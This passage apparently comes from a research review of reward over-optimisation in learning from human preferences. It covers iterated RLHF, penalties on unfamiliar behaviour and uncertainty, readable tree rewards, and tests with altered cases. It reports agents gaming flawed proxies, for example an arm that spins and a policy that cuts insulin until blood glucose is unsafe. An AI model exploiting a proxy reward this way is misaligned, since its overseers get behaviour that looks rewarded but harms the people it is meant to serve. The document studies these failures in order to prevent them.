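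These results don't show how often such failures happen. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments. The experiments used small artificial environments and random rewards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens with rewards learned from people.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, and if this is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rise. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, which may lower the true reward. They also derive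 a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids this fall.

### Fresh comparisons and stated reasons

Asking labellers about the agent's current behaviour should help, since they would then see the spinning arm. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues got much better policies this way in Firefighters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling and training on language models, again with a gold reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach, though it limited how much the model could improve.

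Tien and colleagues had no such success. In a preliminary test, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with older ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor. One possible reason is that each correction removes only the mistake the latest policy exploited, and the next policy may exploit another.

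Labellers can also say why they prefer a trajectory. In the method of Hwang and colleagues, a language model turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the vector space that represents trajectories. Training then makes the reward model explain the preference by differences along this direction and treat the two trajectories as equal in everything else. The reward model learned from two tasks with opposite colours and was tested on picking up a cube with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was 60.0 percent without reasons and 82.0 percent with them. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, it was still 78.3 percent. Policies trained on the rewards learned with reasons also did better with the colours swapped.

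A program supplied all of these reasons, and they always named the right feature. To help in the same way, a nurse would have to say something like "because she covered three shifts last month", since "because it is fairer" only repeats the question.

Another way to separate two features is to change the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns from people's changes to the robot's surroundings as well as from their corrections to its movements. An earlier method that learned only from movement corrections could not separate some features that were correlated in its data.

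### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

A designer can discourage the agent from going where the reward is unreliable, instead of correcting the reward. The usual penalty for language models keeps the new policy's actions close to the starting policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when an agent acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward was based on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

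The table shows true rewards, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
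| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, the two penalties are the same. Both penalties prevented the disasters in the third column, but on the pandemic task even the better one closed little of the gap to the true reward. The results shown are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a designer working with real people couldn't measure the true reward. Only the language model's proxy was a learned reward.

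Tien and colleagues added a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour to a reward learned from comparisons, and it made the results worse. They had trained a network to recognise such behaviour before the agent started learning and never updated it, so the agent could exploit the network's mistakes as well as the reward model's. Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that training such a network more thoroughly greatly reduced the time agents spent in states the starting policy never reached. The penalty therefore seems to work only as well as the network detects unfamiliar behaviour.

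For a value such as fairness, this remedy has another drawback. If the starting policy is unfair, a penalty for moving away from it also discourages the agent from becoming fairer.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A designer can also fit several reward models and distrust behaviour that they score very differently. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two rules for doing this. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. Suppose three models score one trajectory 9, 8 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first trajectory has the higher average, by 6 to 5. The second ranks higher under both rules, by 5 to 1 on the lowest score and by 5 to 4.7 on the average minus a tenth of the variance.

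Taking the lowest score can make the agent too cautious, and it prevents an overestimate only if at least one model doesn't share it. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, three models may all learn to prefer red and agree completely. In a language-model test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble brought only a limited improvement over the starting policy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead proposes a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards, but that model still depends on the same comparisons.

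Liu and colleagues train the policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. This gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. In one version, every reward function is a weighted sum of known features, so a designer can see from the worst-case weights which features leave the policy most vulnerable. That version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features not included in the sum. The designer must also choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

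### Reward models that people can read

A designer who could read the learned reward might notice, before any agent starts to spin, that it rewards spinning. Tien and colleagues found out why the agent spun by calculating how the network's output changed with each input. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) makes the whole reward readable by replacing the network with a decision tree, which groups steps by rules such as "altitude below 50".

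Bewley and colleagues tested these trees on three simulated flying tasks, using 1,000 comparisons answered by a program. On two of the tasks, the trees predicted preferences better than neural networks did, but the policies trained on them were no better. Similarly, a robot trained with a more accurate model of safety costs had been less safe. Compared with training on the true reward, training on the trees lost 4 to 12 percent of the possible improvement over a random policy, while training on the networks lost almost none.

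In return, the researchers could check what the reward model had learned. On a task where one aircraft follows another, the best tree had 17 groups. It correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, since no rule in the tree used a distance below 43.3. It also used features that were not part of the true reward, although these may have helped the agent learn. One group gave a high reward for being far from the other aircraft, and the researchers traced this to a single step in one otherwise good trajectory. Finding the origin of such an error in a neural network would be much harder.

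They could recognise these errors because they had the true reward for comparison. Someone checking a tree for fairness would have to judge each rule by their own understanding of fairness, and could do so only if they understood the features. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, make the policy readable instead, using preferences to guide the search for it during training. They tested this with simulated preferences in two environments.

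### Checking that the reward tracks the value

A designer can test a suspected false clue with altered cases, in which the clue favours one option and the value favours the other. If labellers always chose the nurses' schedule with the longer explanation, as in the earlier example, the designer could swap the two explanations and ask again. If the labellers change their answers, they were judging the explanations, and the designer needs better comparisons. If the labellers keep choosing the same schedule but the reward model switches, the model learned the wrong feature. The colour swap by Hwang and colleagues works the same way. With 100 altered pairs, a measured accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a model that mostly follows the clue.

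The designer still has to guess which clues to test. A readable reward can suggest some, and so can Merker and colleagues' methods for finding features that a person's input leaves unclear.

New environments can reveal false clues that nobody thought of, and they also test the policy separately from the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, even though the reward for the coin was correct. When a policy fails in a new place, the designer can use the learned reward to score both the failed behaviour and some good behaviour, as Tien and colleagues did. If the failed behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault; otherwise, the fault is in how the policy was learned.

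The most direct check is to have people judge the trained policy. In the example with 40 trajectories, looking at the trajectory that the model scored highest would have revealed the mistake. The judges should not have taken part in the labelling, and they should be asked about the value itself, such as "Which schedule is fairer?", rather than their overall preference. They also need information that the labellers lacked, such as a second camera angle on the robot hand or last month's rota for the nurses.

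Repeating this check at intervals during training would show when over-optimisation begins. If the learned reward keeps rising while people start to judge the behaviour as less fair, the designer can go back to an earlier policy. Refitting the reward model to the new answers may improve it, but the next check will then need another set of answers.
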